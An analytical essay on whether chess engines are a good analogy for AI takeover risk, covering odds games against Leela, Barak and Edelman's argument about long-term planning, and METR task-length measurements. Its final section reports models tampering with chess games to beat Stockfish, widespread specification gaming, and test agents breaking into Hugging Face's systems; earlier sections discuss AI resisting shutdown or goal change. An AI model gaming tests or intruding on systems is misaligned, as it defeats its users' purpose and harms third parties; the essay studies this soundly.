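More time to think also helps people. In the Jerusalem tournament, players with an average rating of 2166 had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played most games without a rook. At rook odds, the players won 5 games, drew 8 and lost 18. Players rated about 550 points higher had done no better in blitz. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that results from casual online games overstate Leela's strength, because people who keep winning tend to stop playing or choose a harder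 handicap, and because people copy its fast pace.

One reader of that post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela on about the tenth attempt when Leela started without its bishops and knights. Once most of the pieces were gone, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger. This suggests that a stronger mind has the greatest advantage when it has many options.

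The dispute supports Yudkowsky's point that people can know they will lose without knowing how. It also shows that a program's failure at a task it wasn't designed for is poor evidence of what a better-prepared program could do. But nobody can use it to calculate the odds of winning a conflict with AI, because nobody knows what advantage would correspond to an extra queen. The amateur who beat Stockfish noted that secrets, betrayal and new technology would favour the more intelligent side, but that people who caught a hostile AI early could have a far bigger advantage than an extra queen.

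### What an engine owes to chess

*The Problem* predicts that AI smarter than humans will very probably "stubbornly reorient towards particular targets", whatever goes wrong with its plans. A person who got in the way would then be just another obstacle, as would an attempt to switch the system off or change its goal. The main argument for this is the one Soares gave about long tasks, illustrated with Stockfish. But much of Stockfish's strength and persistence comes from features of chess that most tasks lack.

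The rules of chess never change during a game, and an engine relies on this in every line it calculates. Stockfish can't play Horde, which differs from standard chess only in its rules and starting position. Outside chess, the rules can change partway through a task. If a new law forbids a product that a company is still designing, the company will need people who can do more than calculate under the old rules.

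Both players can also see the whole board, so an engine never has to work out what its opponent knows or use a move to gather information. In poker, a player who bet only when she had good cards would soon reveal her hand, so she has to vary her play. Full information also lets an engine detect when it has achieved its goal, whereas a machine meant to keep a customer happy has to infer from what the customer says whether it has succeeded.

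A chess engine can simulate the game perfectly. It can follow a sacrifice for twenty moves and return to the original position, and the same moves in the real game would lead to exactly the positions it simulated. Outside games, small prediction errors add up. A planner that is right about each step 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has only a 49 per cent chance of being right about 70 steps in a row. The engine can rely on a long plan partly because its simulator makes no such errors.

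A typical chess position offers thirty or forty legal moves, so a program can consider all of them, and AlphaZero could start learning by playing at random. The short list also makes an engine look more dedicated than it is. Stockfish never bribes an opponent or leaves a game to do something else, but it has no move that would let it.

A chess engine is single-minded mostly because everybody agrees on what counts as winning, which lets its programmers compare any two positions using a single number. Stockfish doesn't go easier on a child, because that number doesn't take the opponent's age into account. People who want a bridge usually want it to be safe, cheap, finished by spring and reasonably attractive, and they would be unhappy with a machine that pursued one of these aims the way Stockfish pursues checkmate. A machine could pursue a fixed mixture of these aims just as relentlessly,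 but chess gives no reason to expect that it would.

Finally, chess has one opponent, and whatever helps one side hurts the other. An engine can therefore prepare for the most damaging reply without modeling its opponent's goals. Joshi found that even in chess this works badly for a program that starts a queen down. It would be hopeless in most work with other people. For example, an engineer who expected every supplier to do whatever harmed her most would have no reason to order steel from any of them.

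General systems could still become relentless for other reasons. *The Problem* points out that goal-oriented behaviour is useful, that companies are trying to produce it, and that OpenAI's o1 was more tenacious than earlier models. These points support the prediction that general systems will become relentless better than the analogy with Stockfish does.

### Planning in a noisy world

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman drew a more reassuring conclusion from the differences between chess and the world. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), they argued that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple rules of thumb a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks in longer forecasts because small uncertainties grow. Barak and Edelman expect elaborate strategies for running companies or countries to fail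 for the same reason.

They call a goal long-term if it requires planning on the scale of taking over the world. Winning at chess, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification are all short-term goals by this definition. They accept that somebody may build an AI with long-term goals, but doubt that it would have a decisive advantage over people who have short-term AIs to help them. They imagine a company with AI engineers and a human chief executive competing with a company run entirely by AI, and don't think the AI-run company would obviously win.

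Barak and Edelman take part of their evidence from tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors averaged 7.4, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, and members of parliament 6.4. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to long-range decisions, leaders should have the highest scores. But the scores reflect who gets these jobs, not how much intelligence helps in them. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees also averaged only 5.8, so among chief executives, higher scores went with larger companies.

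Barak and Edelman also think that long tasks are hard to learn by reinforcement. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a learner has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps and receiving a reward, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000. AlphaZero could practise despite this because chess has few legal moves and a program can return to an earlier position to try again, whereas most mistakes in the real world can't be undone.

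One reader replied that an AI would need only a single long-range strategy that people couldn't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. They don't need to, since they claim only that such an advantage is unlikely. Another reader was surprised to see scientists among those with short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had a long-term programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, and nobody could be sure it would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. This objection is stronger, because many of the technical jobs that Barak and Edelman expect AI to do well also involve plans that may take years to produce results.

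A stronger objection is that a long-term goal doesn't require long-term predictions. A sailor can cross an ocean without forecasting the weather for the whole voyage, as long as he corrects his course every day. Soares's argument is about this kind of correction. If AI systems become very good at it, their inability to foresee the next ten years may not hold them back much.

The length of tasks that AI can do has grown quickly since Barak and Edelman wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about three and a half hours for GPT-5. By May, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the most that METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

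These results are evidence against the idea that training stops working as soon as tasks get long. They are much weaker evidence about long-range strategy. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a result that can be scored, so Barak and Edelman would call them short-term even if they took a person a month. The tasks also have no rival trying to stop the model and no laws that change halfway through. A good test of Barak and Edelman's main claim would be to have companies run by people compete with companies run by AI for several years, but nobody has done this yet.

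### Models that tampered with the game

In a 2025 study, Palisade Research, which investigates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told general models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine they had practically no chance of beating by playing well. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models including o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek R1 tampered with the game in a substantial fraction of trials instead of losing it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only after a hint that normal play wouldn't work.

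Time magazine gave figures for an early version of the study in February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games and succeeded in 6 per cent. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11 per cent and never succeeded.

Stockfish couldn't have done the same to its opponents, because it can only make chess moves. The MIRI employee's explanation of why chess programs are safe therefore seems right. Once a system can act in other ways, we can't infer from its harmlessness at chess how it will use them. But the models also differed a lot from one another, so general ability alone doesn't make a system try to win by any available means.

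Later models behave in similar ways on other tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models from all the leading AI companies for specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording or scoring of a task while defeating its purpose. Every company had models that did it. Reinforcement learning on reasoning made it substantially more common, and so did letting a model reason for longer. Standard precautions reduced it but didn't eliminate it. On most tasks, at least one model rarely cheated, so those tasks didn't force models to cheat.

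A serious case also occurred outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the test was scored.

The chess study is easier to explain without a terminal goal, although such cases could mean that a model has one. The researchers gave the models the goal of winning, and the models pursued it in ways the researchers hadn't intended. In Suits's terms, they adopted the pre-lusory goal of a won position without accepting the rules that make reaching it a game. MacIntyre's seven-year-old also has every reason to cheat while playing only for sweets, and winning isn't the child's terminal goal either.

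If winning at chess were a model's terminal goal, we would expect signs of it elsewhere. The model might steer a conversation about gardening towards a game, or object when someone ended the test. Tampering during a game it was told to win is not evidence of such a goal.

A goal of getting high scores on every task is harder to rule out. It would explain cheating at chess and at programming equally well, and it fits what METR found about the agents' interest in scoring. But cheating in many different tests doesn't establish such a goal. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* couldn't determine how much of the cheating came from repeating tricks that had earned reward in training and how much came from a general style of reasoning that the training encourages. A repeated trick might be only a habit, as with the agent that kept collecting keys it didn't need.

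Researchers could test for a persistent interest in scores by giving a model the same task with and without a score. They would need to state clearly which methods are off limits, since a model may otherwise have misunderstood what its users wanted. If a model cheated only when cheating raised its score, across many unrelated tasks and against clear instructions, it would be hard to say it was merely overdoing the goal it had been given. If it stopped once somebody explained the rules, an adopted goal with poorly defined limits would be the better explanation.
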